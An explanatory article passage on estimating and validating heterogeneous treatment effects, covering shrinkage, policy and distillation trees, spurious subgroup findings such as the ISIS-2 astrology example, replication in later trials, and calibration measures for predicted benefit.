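Better algorithms can't fix unmeasured confounding. The simulated data in *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Machine Learning* include a hidden factor that raises both the chance of treatment and the outcome. None of the five meta-learners can adjust for this factor, so they will tend to make the treatment look better than it is. Random assignment would prevent this bias, but a doubly robust method would not, because it protects only against errors in the outcome model or the treatment model.

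Effect estimates for small groups are imprecise even in a perfect trial. Suppose the invented drug's trial enrols only 160 patients, 40 of them from group B, and treats half of each group. Even if the observed effect in group B is exactly −20 points, its standard error is about 15 points. Most methods handle such noise through regularisation, which makes a model simpler or pulls its uncertain estimates towards the average. A typical version uses the Bayesian rule described earlier, with the overall effect as the old estimate and the group's observed effect as the study result. The group's result again gets a weight of v²/(v² + s²), where s is its standard error and v is how much effects usually differ between groups. If v is 10 points, the weight is about 0.3. With an overall effect of 10 points, the estimate for group B becomes 0.3 × (−20) + 0.7 × 10, or about +1. An advisor using this estimate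 might recommend the drug to patients it harms. With ten times as many patients, the weight would be about 0.8 and the estimate about −14.

Bi and colleagues call this kind of sharing "borrowing" and explain that too much of it biases the estimate for an unusual group, while too little makes the estimates unstable. Regularisation can lower the average error across all groups while making the estimate for a small, unusual group worse. Causal forests don't use this formula but have the same problem. Athey and colleagues explain that when few people resemble the person in question, the forest has to use data from less similar people, and its estimate drifts towards the overall average.

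### Turning estimates into groups that people can use

A fitted forest can produce a different effect estimate for every patient, and these estimates are hard to check or explain. One solution is to report average effects by band of predicted benefit. Athey and colleagues divided their students into ten parts and predicted the effects in each part with a forest fitted to the other nine. They sorted the students into four bands by predicted effect and compared the outcomes of treated and untreated students within each band. Random assignment makes this comparison valid even if the predictions are poor.

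The experiment took place at community colleges of the City University of New York. In 2017, text and email reminders raised the share of students who renewed their aid application by the priority deadline from 37% to 43%. The forest's estimates of the effect ranged from about zero to 15 percentage points. In the analysis that used only information from before the spring semester, the actual effect was about 5 points larger in the upper two bands than in the lower two. In one of the analyses, the actual effects did not follow the predicted order of the bands.

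Bands show how much effects differ but not who belongs in each. Enrolment explained much of the difference among these students, because reminders had less effect on those who had dropped out by the time the messages went out. Dividing students by enrolment separated large effects from small ones about as well as dividing them by the forest's predictions.

A policy tree is a short decision tree that gives a recommendation directly, with each branch ending in "treat" or "do not treat". The analyst chooses the tree with the highest estimated total benefit, which is the sum of the doubly robust scores of everyone the tree would treat, minus the burden of treating them. Suppose doctors consider the burden of the invented drug equivalent to 5 percentage points of recovery. Treating everyone then has a net benefit of 1,000 × (0.10 − 0.05) = 50 recoveries, while treating only group A has a net benefit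 of 750 × (0.20 − 0.05) = 112.5.

A policy tree may group people with very different treatment effects together if it recommends the same intervention for them, so it describes those effects poorly even though it is useful for choosing interventions. Its estimated benefit will also be too high if researchers use the same data to choose the tree and evaluate it.

#### Causal distillation trees

Huang, Tang and Kenney (2025), in *Distilling heterogeneous treatment effects*, developed a method for describing the groups themselves. A single causal tree is easy to read, but small changes in the data can produce very different groups. Their causal distillation trees work in three steps:

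1. A flexible "teacher" model, such as a causal forest, predicts an effect for each person.
2. A small "student" tree learns to reproduce these predictions from people's characteristics. Its branches define the groups.
3. The researchers estimate the average effect in each group from data that neither model has used.

The teacher model smooths out much of the noise before the tree splits the data. In simulations with 500 people and ten characteristics, causal trees often split on characteristics unrelated to the effect, while linear models often missed real groups. Distillation generally found the right characteristics and estimated the group effects more accurately.

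Huang and colleagues choose the teacher whose groups stay most similar when the analysis is repeated on random resamples of the data. To compare two versions of the groups, they take all pairs of people who share a group in either version and calculate the fraction who are together in both. Their index averages this fraction over groups, so that large groups don't dominate, and runs from 0 to 1. In the simulations, choosing the teacher with the highest score generally led to more accurate groups, but a model that repeats the same mistake in every resample can also score highly.

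One test of the method used a trial that compared the HIV drug zidovudine alone with a combination of zidovudine and zalcitabine. Half of the data was used to find the groups and the other half to estimate the effects. The tree grouped patients by weight, CD8 immune cell count and how long they had already taken antiretroviral drugs. Heavier patients benefited more from the combination. Lighter patients benefited significantly only if they had both a high CD8 count and a long history of treatment.

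Huang and colleagues take it as a good sign that all three characteristics are known to matter in HIV. This is fairly weak evidence, because experts can often find a plausible reason for whichever groups an algorithm produces. Results from a new trial would be more convincing.

The student tree can also miss real groups. Standard algorithms add one split at a time, so they may fail when two characteristics matter only in combination. If a drug helped young women and old men but harmed young men and old women, neither age nor sex would show a difference on its own. Huang and colleagues note that unless some single characteristic shows a difference at each step, a standard tree can fail even with unlimited data.

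Inoue describes a similar two-step method from 2025, called pragmatic subgroup discovery. Researchers again fit a tree to predicted effects, but they choose and sometimes modify its inputs to suit clinical practice, for example by using age over 65 or systolic blood pressure over 130. This makes the groups easier to use, but somewhat less accurate if the effect changes at age 58 or 72.

### Predicted risk and predicted benefit

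Many prediction tools estimate a person's risk of a bad outcome, and doctors and officials often give priority to those at highest risk. This works well when treatment reduces everyone's risk by the same proportion, which is called risk magnification. But a person's risk without treatment doesn't always show how much treatment would help. Someone may be at high risk from a disease that the treatment can no longer affect.

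The student-aid experiment shows how much this can matter. Athey and colleagues used the 2017 data to estimate what would have happened if only half of the students had received reminders. The table compares several ways of choosing that half. The last column shows the estimated improvement from each as a share of the improvement from reminding everyone.

| Students who get reminders | Share of full improvement |
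|---|---|
| A random half | 50% |
| The half least likely to apply on time without a reminder | Less than a third |
| The half with the largest effects predicted by a causal forest | 68% (95% interval 60–77%) |
| The half with the largest effects predicted by a simpler model | About 75% (95% interval 67–84%) |

Sending reminders to the students who seemed to need help most was worse than choosing students at random. Athey and colleagues suggest that a reminder is too weak to persuade students who are unlikely to apply, but can be enough for those close to applying.

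The simpler model first predicted each student's chance of applying without a reminder. It then assumed that a reminder multiplies everyone's odds by the same amount. If the odds are multiplied by 1.35, a student's chance rises from 50% to 57%, but only from 10% to 13% or from 90% to 92%. The model therefore prioritizes students whose chance of applying is near 50%. This model did at least as well as the forest because researchers can predict who will apply much more accurately than they can estimate how effects differ. In simulations based on the same data, the forest did best when effects varied much more widely, and did relatively worse when the sample was half as large and effects varied little.

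This doesn't mean that reminders, or treatments in general, work best for people at moderate risk. Targeting the students most likely to apply also did well in this experiment, and nobody could have known beforehand which rule would work.

#### Blood pressure

Inoue, Athey and Tsugawa (2023), in *Machine-learning-based high-benefit approach*, made a similar comparison with data on 10,672 participants in two trials that randomly assigned people to aim for a systolic blood pressure below 120 or below 140. They compared treating everyone whose pressure was at least 130, the "high-risk approach", with treating everyone for whom a causal forest predicted a benefit, the "high-benefit approach". They estimated that intensive treatment would lower the three-year risk of a cardiovascular event by 1.65 percentage points among people selected by blood pressure and by 9.36 points among those selected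 by the forest.

The second figure is hard to believe. In the trials as a whole, 9.3% of people on standard treatment and 7.7% on intensive treatment had an event, a difference of 1.6 points. The forest predicted a benefit for 80% of participants. If intensive treatment lowered their risk by 9.36 points, it must have raised the risk of the other 20% by about 30 points for the overall reduction to be only 1.6. The true advantage of the high-benefit approach is probably much smaller. Such exaggeration often comes from using the same outcomes to select a group and to measure the effect in it, but the researchers used cross-fitting to prevent this, so the cause is unclear.

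The study shows that the two approaches can select different people. Average blood pressure was almost identical in people with and without a predicted benefit, at about 139. Median ten-year cardiovascular risk on a standard score was higher in those without a predicted benefit, at 27% compared with 22%.

#### Other examples

Inoue also discusses the Oregon Health Insurance Experiment, in which Medicaid, a US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, did not significantly improve blood pressure on average. A later analysis with causal forests found an improvement in one subgroup, people who had previously spent little or nothing on healthcare. A tool that ranked people by past medical spending, highest first, would have put this subgroup last.

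Ranking people by benefit puts those at high risk who gain little from a treatment at the bottom of the list, although they may need help more than anyone. Inoue argues that doctors should look for other treatments for them. An AI advisor that reports only a low predicted benefit could lead these patients to think that nothing can be done.

### Accurate estimates and good decisions

A treatment is worth giving if its effect is large enough to justify the cost and burden. Errors in the estimated effect do no harm if they don't change that decision. Two hypothetical models of the invented drug illustrate this, assuming that only recovery matters.

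| | Predicted effect, group A | Predicted effect, group B | Typical error | Recommendation | Recoveries per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | +20 | −20 | – | Treat only group A | 650 |
| First model | +2 | −2 | 18 points | Treat only group A | 650 |
| Second model | +20 | +1 | 10.5 points | Treat everyone | 600 |

The typical error here is the root-mean-square error, the usual measure of a model's accuracy. The second model is more accurate by this measure, but following its advice leads to 50 fewer recoveries. The first model's advice is as good as possible, although its estimates would badly mislead a patient who wanted to know how much the drug helps.

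*Should I Stay or Should I Show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem in a different setting, where the treatment is showing people extra information, such as a machine's prediction, before they make a decision. The benefit is the reduction in the person's expected error. With a limited budget, the best policy is to show the information where this benefit is largest, and never where it is negative. The policy therefore depends on the sign and ranking of the estimated benefits.

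They also prove a limit on how much a policy based on estimates can lose compared with the best possible one:

loss ≤ √(share treated by best policy + share treated by estimated policy) × typical error.

Smaller errors therefore lower the limit on the loss, but the actual loss can be far below that limit. For the invented drug, the first model's limit is 220 lost recoveries per 1,000 patients, and its actual loss is zero. For the second model, the limit is 139 and the actual loss is 50. Giacchetta and colleagues point out that errors have no effect on the loss wherever both policies make the same choice.

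An error matters most when it reverses the recommendation for people whose true effect is large. If a treatment's net benefit for someone is close to zero, even a perfect model would improve their outcome very little. Developers who only want to choose whom to treat can therefore test the recommendations directly, by using trial data to estimate the outcomes of following them. Athey and colleagues did this for the reminders. Their forest did not reliably predict the size of the effects, but choosing people by its ranking still beat random selection.

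Even a perfectly accurate CATE estimate is not enough to choose a treatment, because it covers only one outcome. A model of recovery leaves out nausea, cost and whatever else the patient cares about. An advisor that tells patients how large their benefit will be needs accurate numbers as well as a good ranking.

### Using AI to run the analysis

Some researchers are trying to leave analysts with fewer choices to make. Causal foundation models, for example, learn from many simulated datasets in which both potential outcomes are known. An analyst can then apply the model to new data without building an estimator from scratch. The results depend on how well the simulations resemble the real problem, and unmeasured confounding remains just as serious a problem.

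Another option is to let an AI agent write and run the analysis. Wong and Creux (2026) tested this at the rental company Airbnb in *Closing the Loop*. They gave an agent experimental data with a million observations and set it six goals, including recognising the type of experiment, estimating effects for different customer segments, and building a policy for whom to treat. Without special tools, the agent wrote about 1,000 lines of code in 25 minutes and met three of the goals.

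It calculated a simple average effect correctly. When people could choose whether to take up the treatment they were offered, it estimated the effect among those who took it up because of the offer, but did not convert this into the required average effect for everyone. It also made an algebraic mistake when the experiment had assigned whole groups of people together. It was prompted to use customers' characteristics to make the estimates more precise, and did so for the average effect but not when building the policy.

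Wong and Creux then gave the agent a software framework they had written, which records the experiment's method of assigning treatments and selects a suitable model. With the framework, the agent met all six goals in 120 lines of code, and the analysis took three minutes. The comparison favours the framework, because its developers also chose the goals. The paper doesn't name the agent's underlying model, and newer models may make fewer of these mistakes. Wong and Creux acknowledge that even this agent could correct its first error after careful prompting, but a user would have to recognise the error to write that prompt.

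The framework also covers only randomised experiments. An agent working with ordinary medical records would have to judge whether the data contain every important reason why some patients received the drug and others did not, which no software can establish from the records alone.

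## Telling real subgroup differences from chance ones

A causal forest or a meta-learner will produce groups with different estimated effects even if the true effect is the same for everyone. Patients' outcomes vary, so in any trial some groups will seem by chance to benefit more from treatment than others. An AI system that treats every such difference as real may withhold treatment from people it would help.

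### The 16-fold rule

Statisticians call a difference between two groups' effects an interaction. Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, considers a trial with N patients, half of them in each of two groups, that gives the treatment to half of each group. If outcomes have a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the average effect is

√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N.

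The interaction is one group's effect minus the other's. It depends on four averages, each from only N/4 patients, so its standard error is twice as large:

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N.

If the interaction is also half the size of the average effect, its ratio to its standard error is a quarter of the average effect's ratio. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so matching the average effect's ratio takes 4² = 16 times as many patients. The multiple depends on how large the interaction is.

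| Effects in the two groups | Average effect | Interaction | Patients needed, compared with the average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 and 15 | 20 | 10 | 16 times as many |
| 30 and 10 | 20 | 20 | 4 times as many |
| 40 and 0 | 20 | 40 | The same number |

Gelman considers the first row a reasonable default for medicine and psychology, where researchers usually expect an effect to vary somewhat but not to vanish. The invented drug is an extreme exception, with an interaction of 40 percentage points and an average effect of only 10. A trial would need about 780 patients for an 80% chance of detecting the average effect, but only about 260 to detect the difference between groups A and B.

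Under the default assumption, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect has about a 10% chance of detecting the interaction. If it does, the estimated interaction will on average be more than three times its true size, because only an exaggerated estimate can reach statistical significance in a trial of that size.

When a study has little chance of detecting real subgroup differences, false findings can easily outnumber true ones. Suppose researchers test 100 characteristics, 20 of which really change the effect. With a 10% chance of detecting each, they will find about two of the 20. At the usual 5% threshold, about four of the other 80 will appear significant, so about four of the six findings will be false. Gelman still thinks researchers should study interactions, but that they should accept very uncertain estimates and stop looking for statistically significant results.

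### How a search produces false groups

A researcher whose main result is disappointing can divide the sample by one characteristic after another until one gives a significant interaction. Testing 20 unrelated characteristics, none of which matters, gives a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one. The statistics blog Data Colada suggests that this kind of search is the main reason so many published interaction studies seem to succeed.

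The best-known demonstration is ISIS-2, a trial that randomly assigned 17,187 people with heart attacks to aspirin or a placebo. Editors at the *Lancet* wanted to publish a table of subgroup results. According to Testing Treatments' *The perils and pitfalls of subgroup analysis*, the researchers agreed on condition that the first line compared patients by astrological sign. The table below gives deaths within five weeks, from *Three examples, one hypothetical and two real, of apparent "interactions"* by EBCTCG, an Oxford-based collaboration of breast cancer researchers.

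| Birth sign | Deaths on aspirin | Deaths on placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini or Libra | 150 | 147 |
| All other signs | 654 | 869 |
| Everyone | 804 | 1,016 |

Aspirin seemed not to help people born under Gemini or Libra. An AI advisor that personalised its answer using the patient's row in this table would tell them not to take it.

A standard significance test would not have prevented this mistake. If equal numbers of patients in each row took aspirin and placebo, the difference between these two signs and the other ten has a p-value of about 0.02. That calculation is valid only for groups chosen in advance. Twelve signs make 66 possible pairs, and the researchers picked this one after seeing the results.

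In an earlier trial, ISIS-1, the heart drug atenolol appeared to reduce deaths in the first day or so by 71% among Leos, compared with 30% overall. Over the first week, however, only Scorpios showed a significant benefit. Smit, Torres and colleagues (2026), in *The heterogeneous treatment effect of adjuvant therapy with corticosteroids*, cite a trial of carotid artery surgery in which the effect varied by month of birth (p < 0.001). They note that researchers would have found it hard to ignore such a result if the characteristic had been more plausible.

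Another common mistake is to conclude that effects differ because one group's result is significant and another's is not. In EBCTCG's hypothetical trial, 40 of 1,000 treated patients die, compared with 60 of 1,000 untreated ones. Among patients born on odd dates, 22 of 500 treated and 38 of 500 untreated patients die, which is a significant difference. Among those born on even dates, the deaths are 18 and 22, which is not a significant difference. Yet chance alone would produce a contrast at least this large about one time in eight. Researchers can avoid the mistake by testing the difference between the two effects directly.

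### Testing on data the search has not used

The simplest safeguard is prespecification. Before seeing any results, researchers name the few characteristics they will test, the cut-off for each, and which group they expect to benefit more. Predicting which group will benefit more is useful because a chance difference will be in the opposite direction half the time.

Researchers who test only prespecified subgroups cannot discover differences that nobody expected. Sample splitting lets them search freely in one part of the data and then test what they find in the rest. As with the "honest" trees described earlier, this leaves fewer patients for each step, which is a serious drawback because detecting interactions already requires large samples.

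A fitted model may predict a different effect for every person, and testing all these predictions at once is difficult. In *ML for CATEs*, DiazOrdaz describes a less ambitious goal, which is to find out only whether effects vary and who has the largest ones. A grouped-effects test checks whether effects vary by comparing treated and untreated people within bands of predicted effect, as Athey and colleagues did for the student-aid reminders. If the predicted differences are real, the actual effects in these bands should follow the predicted order. The result can depend on how the data are randomly split, so analysts often repeat the test with many splits.

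A rank-weighted test uses the whole ranking instead of a few groups. For the fraction q of patients with the highest predicted benefit, it calculates

gain(q) = average effect among these patients − average effect among all patients.

The model's score is the average of gain(q) over all values of q. A random ranking scores about zero. A perfect ranking for the invented drug puts everyone in group A first, so the gain is 20 − 10 = 10 percentage points until q reaches 0.75. The gain then falls to zero as members of group B are added, giving a score of about 8.6 points. A ranking that put group B first would have a negative score. A common variant, the Qini score, multiplies each gain by q, which gives more weight to policies that treat many people.

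### Shrinking a group's estimate

Shrinkage, described in the previous section, pulls a group's result towards the overall effect instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict on whether the difference is real. The group's own result gets the weight v²/(v² + s²), where s is its standard error and v is how much effects usually differ between groups.

ISIS-2 shows what this does to a false finding. The trial's report, as quoted in SHEU's *Astrology aspirin and your heart*, put the effect of aspirin among Geminis and Libras at a 9% increase in deaths, with a standard error of 13 points. Across all patients, aspirin reduced deaths by about 21%. Suppose that effects really do differ between signs by about 5 points, which is generous to astrology. The weight on the group's own result is then

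5²/(5² + 13²) = 0.13,

and the new estimate is 0.13 × 9 + 0.87 × (−21), or about −17. An advisor using this estimate would tell Geminis and Libras that aspirin reduces deaths by 17%, and would recommend it.

The result depends heavily on v. With a v of 20 points, the weight would be 0.7 and aspirin would again appear to have no effect in this group. If there are many groups, analysts can estimate v from the data. Chance alone gives the groups' estimated effects a variance of about s², so v² is roughly the observed variance of those effects minus s². With only two or three groups, this estimate is very unreliable, and v is mostly a judgement about how plausible the difference was to begin with.

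### What clinicians look for

Clinical researchers have a checklist for subgroup claims called ICEMAN, the Instrument to Assess Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses. For randomised trials, it has five main questions:

- Did the researchers predict the direction of the difference?
- Did earlier evidence support it?
- Does a test of the interaction suggest that chance is an unlikely explanation?
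- Did the researchers test only a small number of characteristics?
- If the characteristic is continuous, such as age, did they avoid an arbitrary cut-off chosen from the data?

Reviewers then rate the claim's credibility from very low to high. Selby and colleagues don't let any single answer on the checklist decide that rating, not even the one on statistical significance.

ICEMAN was designed for one characteristic at a time. The PATH (Predictive Approaches to Treatment effect Heterogeneity) statement, which an expert panel published in 2020, covers models that combine several characteristics. It distinguishes two approaches.

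In risk modelling, researchers predict each patient's risk of the bad outcome, divide patients into bands by risk, and compare the treatment's effect across the bands. The panel recommends this whenever a trial finds an overall effect, preferably with an existing risk model. In effect modelling, researchers model how the treatment's effect varies with patients' characteristics, as in a causal forest. The panel recommends this when researchers know or strongly suspect which characteristics matter. It also advises using methods that limit false findings, such as shrinkage, and testing the model on separate patients if possible. It urges caution about looking for differences at all in trials that find no overall effect.

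Selby and colleagues reviewed 65 reports that cited the statement. They judged 20 of 23 (87%) claims from risk models credible, but only 10 of 31 (32%) from effect models. Many researchers had not followed the panel's advice. Effect models considered a median of 17 characteristics, and only 7 of 41 analyses kept to a few characteristics with strong prior evidence. Eleven of the 12 effect-modelling reports on trials with no overall effect claimed to find differences, and the reviewers considered three of these credible.

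These percentages don't measure how many of the claims are true. A risk model meets most of the criteria almost automatically, because it tests only one characteristic, the risk score, and has strong theory behind it. But there is also direct evidence that effect models are unreliable. Two reports applied causal forests to the same two blood pressure trials, and only one found that effects varied.

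Nine of the ten credible claims from effect models had held up when tested on separate patients. Seven reports used both approaches on the same data, and effect modelling added something new in only one, which studied corticosteroids for pneumonia.

### Findings tested in a second trial

#### Corticosteroids for pneumonia

Smit, Van Der Zee and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting benefit from adjuvant therapy with corticosteroids in community-acquired pneumonia*, trained a model on six trials with 1,869 patients. They started with 20 characteristics and used LASSO, a form of regression that shrinks weak interactions to zero. The only interaction left was between treatment and C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation. The model predicted that corticosteroids would reduce deaths in patients whose C-reactive protein was above 204 mg per litre.

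The researchers published the model and their plan for testing it before they received data from two further trials, with 1,355 patients. Above the cut-off, 6.1% of patients on corticosteroids died within 30 days, compared with 13.0% on placebo. Below it, the odds of dying were almost the same on corticosteroids as on placebo (odds ratio 0.98, 95% interval 0.63 to 1.50). The test for a difference in treatment effect between the two groups gave a p-value of 0.026. Causal forests and other flexible methods did worse on the same data.

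Corticosteroids were not shown to work better in patients with worse scores on a standard measure of pneumonia severity, though some doctors had expected this. Choosing whom to treat based on C-reactive protein could spare many patients the side effects. Corticosteroids raised the rate of high blood sugar from 12.8% to 24.8% and of hospital readmission from 3.7% to 7.0% in the trials that recorded these outcomes.

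This finding held up in a demanding test, but other evidence is less favourable. The 2026 review by Smit and colleagues reports that an earlier analysis of individual patients' data found no difference in effect between patients above and below a C-reactive protein cut-off of 188. REMAP-CAP, a 2025 trial in severe pneumonia, found no benefit from corticosteroids overall. Its results by C-reactive protein had not been published at the time of the review, so its data could provide another independent test. According to the review, the trial is too small to settle the question alone, but a difference in the same direction would strengthen the case.

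#### Oxygen for patients on ventilators

Trials comparing lower and higher blood oxygen targets in ventilated patients have generally found no difference in deaths. In *Individualized Treatment Effects of Oxygen Targets in Mechanically Ventilated Critically Ill Adults*, Buell, Spicer and colleagues (2024) investigated whether benefits to some patients and harms to others cancel out in this average. They trained an R-learner to predict individual treatment effects using 1,682 patients from an American trial, then tested it on 965 patients from a trial in Australia and New Zealand. For patients in the second trial, the predicted effect of the lower target ranged from a 27 percentage point reduction in 28-day mortality to a 34 percentage point increase. They divided these patients into thirds by predicted effect.

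| Model's prediction | Deaths, lower target | Deaths, higher target | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower target better | 32.7% | 38.9% | −6.1 (−16.5 to 4.3) |
| Little difference | 28.7% | 28.5% | 0.2 (−9.6 to 10.0) |
| Higher target better | 32.9% | 19.9% | 13.0 (3.5 to 22.6) |

The effects followed the predicted order, and the test for variation gave a p-value of 0.02. Only the last third had a clear effect by itself. The model scored 0.55 (95% interval 0.50 to 0.60) on a measure of how well it ranks patients by benefit, where 0.5 is no better than chance. It did worse when the researchers swapped the trials, perhaps because the Australian and New Zealand trial provided fewer patients to learn from.

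Buell and colleagues estimate that if every patient had received the target the model preferred, mortality would have been 6.4 points lower than under random assignment. The table suggests a reduction of only about 3 points, because random assignment had already given about half of the patients the preferred target. The 6.4-point figure is close to the average difference in mortality between receiving the preferred target and receiving the other one.

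Even 3 points would be a large gain for a change that needs no new drug. UChicago Medicine's *Personalized oxygenation could improve outcomes for patients on ventilators* quotes an editorial by the critical care specialist Derek Angus, who wrote that the consequences would be "staggering" if the results were true and applied to other patients.

Later evidence does not settle whether the effect of oxygen targets varies between patients. Martin, Gould and Shahid (2025), in *Conservative Oxygen Therapy in Mechanically Ventilated Critically Ill Adult Patients*, report a British trial in which lower oxygen exposure again did not reduce deaths overall. That result is consistent with an effect that varies between patients and with no effect at all. A 2026 review, *Conservative Oxygen Targets in Mechanically Ventilated Patients (OXY-BREATHES)*, suggests that lower targets may help patients with sepsis,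 but in Buell and colleagues' study, sepsis was more common among patients for whom the model favored a higher target.

MEGA-ROX, a trial of about 40,000 patients that was still running at the time of the review, has prespecified subgroups for sepsis and two kinds of brain injury. It will be a much stronger test of these differences, though not of the model's combined predictions. Buell and colleagues call for a prospective trial of individualised targets. Such a trial could randomly assign patients to a model's recommended target or to usual care, to measure directly whether following the model saves lives.

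#### Findings that did not hold up

Raghavan, Josey and colleagues (2021), in *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effects based on causal forests*, studied intensive blood sugar control in type 2 diabetes. In the ACCORD trial, which had about 10,000 participants, a causal forest had found groups in which the treatment affected mortality differently. The differences did not reappear in similar groups in a second trial of about 1,800 American veterans. That trial was small enough to miss a real difference, so its result casts doubt on the differences found in ACCORD but does not disprove them.

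In acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure, researchers sorted patients into two types by their level of inflammation. The two types seemed to respond differently to higher ventilator pressure, which encouraged many similar studies in intensive care. According to the 2026 review by Smit and colleagues, the finding did not replicate in another trial and may have been a false positive.

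Selby and colleagues' review includes several more successes. One model predicted which of two diabetes drugs would lower a patient's blood sugar more, and it performed well in a separate group of 18,741 patients. But the data from that group were observational, so doctors' reasons for choosing each drug could have affected the comparison. Successful tests may also be more likely to be published than failures, which would make these models look more reliable than they are.

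### Which mistake costs more

Acting on a false subgroup difference can kill patients. In ISIS-2, 9.4% of patients died on aspirin and 11.8% on placebo. At those rates, a hospital that withheld aspirin from Geminis and Libras would cause about 25 extra deaths per 1,000 of them treated.

Ignoring a real difference also does harm. Selby and colleagues cite a trial of apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots, in cancer outpatients. The drug roughly halved the overall rate of clots. But the two-thirds of patients with the lowest risk gained nothing and had more bleeding, so an advisor that reported only the average would recommend a harmful drug to most people in the trial.

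The invented drug shows how to compare the two mistakes. Suppose a trial finds an average benefit of 10 points and signs of harm in group B, but the advisor isn't sure that the difference is real. If it is real, withholding the drug from the 250 people in group B saves 50 recoveries. If it is false and the drug helps everyone by 10 points, withholding it loses 25. Withholding is therefore the better choice if the probability p that the difference is real satisfies

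50p > 25(1 − p), or p > 1/3.

This standard is lower than what most people would call proof, but a statistically significant finding can still fail to meet it. In the earlier example with 100 characteristics, only two of the six significant findings were real.

The calculation changes if the claim is that the drug does nothing for group B. Withholding the drug then saves no recoveries if the claim is true, and still loses 25 recoveries if it is false. Unless the side effects or costs are substantial, the advisor should keep recommending the drug until the evidence is very strong. Many subgroup claims, including the one about Geminis and Libras, are claims of no benefit. The advisor should mention a credible sign of serious harm on much weaker evidence, along with how uncertain it is and whether anyone has tested it in a second trial.

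## Calibration of predicted effects across groups

A model can correctly identify the people who benefit most from a treatment and still be wrong about how much they benefit. That matters when an advisor gives the number to a patient, who may have to weigh it against side effects. A model's predicted effects are calibrated if, among people given the same prediction, the average true effect equals that prediction. If a calibrated model predicts that a treatment will raise the chance of recovery by 15 percentage points for each of 400 patients, treating all of them should produce about 60 more recoveries than treating none.

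In *Nonparametric Assessment of the Calibration of Individualized Treatment Effects*, Sadatsafavi, Hoogland and colleagues (2026) call this moderate calibration. Mean calibration is weaker and requires only that the average prediction match the average effect. Strong calibration, which the researchers consider unachievable, requires correct predictions for every combination of characteristics.

### Checking predictions against a trial

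Predicted effects are harder to check than predicted risks, because nobody can observe a treatment's effect on an individual. If a model predicts a 30% risk of death for each of 100 patients, researchers can check whether about 30 of them die. To check predicted effects, they compare treated and untreated people within bands of predicted effect, as in the student-aid experiment, but they check whether each band's effect is the predicted size as well as whether the bands are in the predicted order. With observational data, they can average the doubly robust scores in each band, provided there is no unmeasured confounding.

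A model can predict risks well and still predict treatment effects badly. Suppose a patient's risk is 40% with or without a drug, and a model predicts 38% with it and 42% without. Each prediction is off by only 2 points, but together they imply a 4-point benefit that doesn't exist. *Performance metrics for models designed to predict treatment effect* (Maas, Kent and colleagues, 2023) shows this in a simulated trial of 3,600 patients, where a model's predicted risks were reasonably well calibrated but its predicted effects were not. Conversely, if both predicted risks are 5 points too high, the errors cancel and the predicted effect is right.

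Schefft, Stuke and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction of Treatment Benefit With Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression*, carried out a check of this kind. They fitted a model to 923 participants from two trials of online therapy, using 12 characteristics such as age, education and severity of depression. They then tested it on three other trials:

1. Use the model, without refitting it, to predict each participant's benefit in points on a 27-point depression scale.
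2. Sort the participants into four bands by predicted benefit.
3. In each band, subtract the average improvement of untreated participants from that of treated participants.
4. Fit a line through the four pairs of predicted and observed benefits.

A perfectly calibrated model gives a line with a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. A slope between 0 and 1 means the model exaggerates the differences between patients. The slopes were positive in all three trials, which suggests the ranking carried over. But in the trial with 170 participants, the slope was 0.64, with a 95% interval from −1.12 to 2.40. Each band held only about 40 people, so the interval was too wide to distinguish a perfectly calibrated model from one with no predictive value.

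Schefft and colleagues also estimated that withholding the therapy from the quarter of patients with the lowest predicted benefit would worsen outcomes across the whole population. This isn't surprising, because the predicted benefits ranged from 0 to 4.5 points. Patients in that quarter would gain less from the therapy than others, but they would lose that gain without it.

The number of bands is arbitrary and can change the result. Sadatsafavi and colleagues avoid bands by ordering a trial's patients from smallest to largest predicted effect and keeping a running total of the prediction errors. If the model is calibrated, the total fluctuates around zero. If the predicted differences between patients are too large, the total rises and then falls back. They test whether the total moves further from zero than chance would explain.

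### Putting a number on the error

*Calibration Error for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Xu and Yadlowsky, 2022) defines calibration error as the average, across people, of the squared difference between a person's predicted effect and the average true effect among everyone with the same prediction.

The obvious way to estimate it is to use each band's observed effect in place of the true one. This makes every model look worse than it is, because chance moves the observed effect away from the prediction and squaring turns all such movements into positive errors. Xu and Yadlowsky's robust estimate replaces the square with a product:

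(person's doubly robust score − prediction) × (average score of the others in the band − prediction).

The chance errors in the two brackets are unrelated, so they tend to cancel over many people. In simulations with 500 people and a perfectly calibrated model, the correct answer was zero. The obvious estimate averaged 0.22 and the robust one −0.01. The true effects had a variance of only 0.25, so an error of 0.22 made the model look very badly calibrated.

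They then compared two models on data from an online advertising experiment, using 320,000 users to fit the models and another 320,000 to test them. Advertising raised the conversion rate, the share of users who did what the advertiser wanted, by 0.12 percentage points on average. The estimated typical error was zero for a causal forest and about 0.2 points for an S-learner, which predicted almost no effect for most users. The forest was clearly better, but the upper confidence limit for its error was about 0.09 points, or three-quarters of the average effect, even though the test sample was far larger than most medical trials.

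Sadatsafavi and colleagues' test starts from the assumption that the model is calibrated. A small trial can have too little data to reject that assumption, so passing the test in a small trial is weak evidence of calibration. Xu and Yadlowsky recommend deciding beforehand how large an error would be tolerable, and accepting the model only if the data rule out a larger one.

### The concordance statistic for benefit

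Many medical studies report a different score, the concordance statistic for benefit ("C-for-benefit"), which measures how well predictions rank patients by benefit. Researchers match each untreated patient with a similar treated one. If the outcome is death, a pair counts as +1 when only the untreated patient dies, −1 when only the treated patient dies, and 0 otherwise. They then compare pairs with different results. The score is the proportion of these comparisons in which the pair with the better result also had the larger predicted benefit. Random guessing scores 0.5.

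The score does not measure calibration, since doubling every prediction would leave the ranking unchanged. It is also hard to interpret, because a score in the low 0.6s may be close to the best possible. In a simulation by Maas and colleagues, the model that generated the data scored only 0.639. To measure calibration, they propose adding the average distance between predicted and observed benefit after smoothing, based on the same matched pairs. This distance was 0.002 for the correct model and at least 0.043 for models they deliberately distorted.

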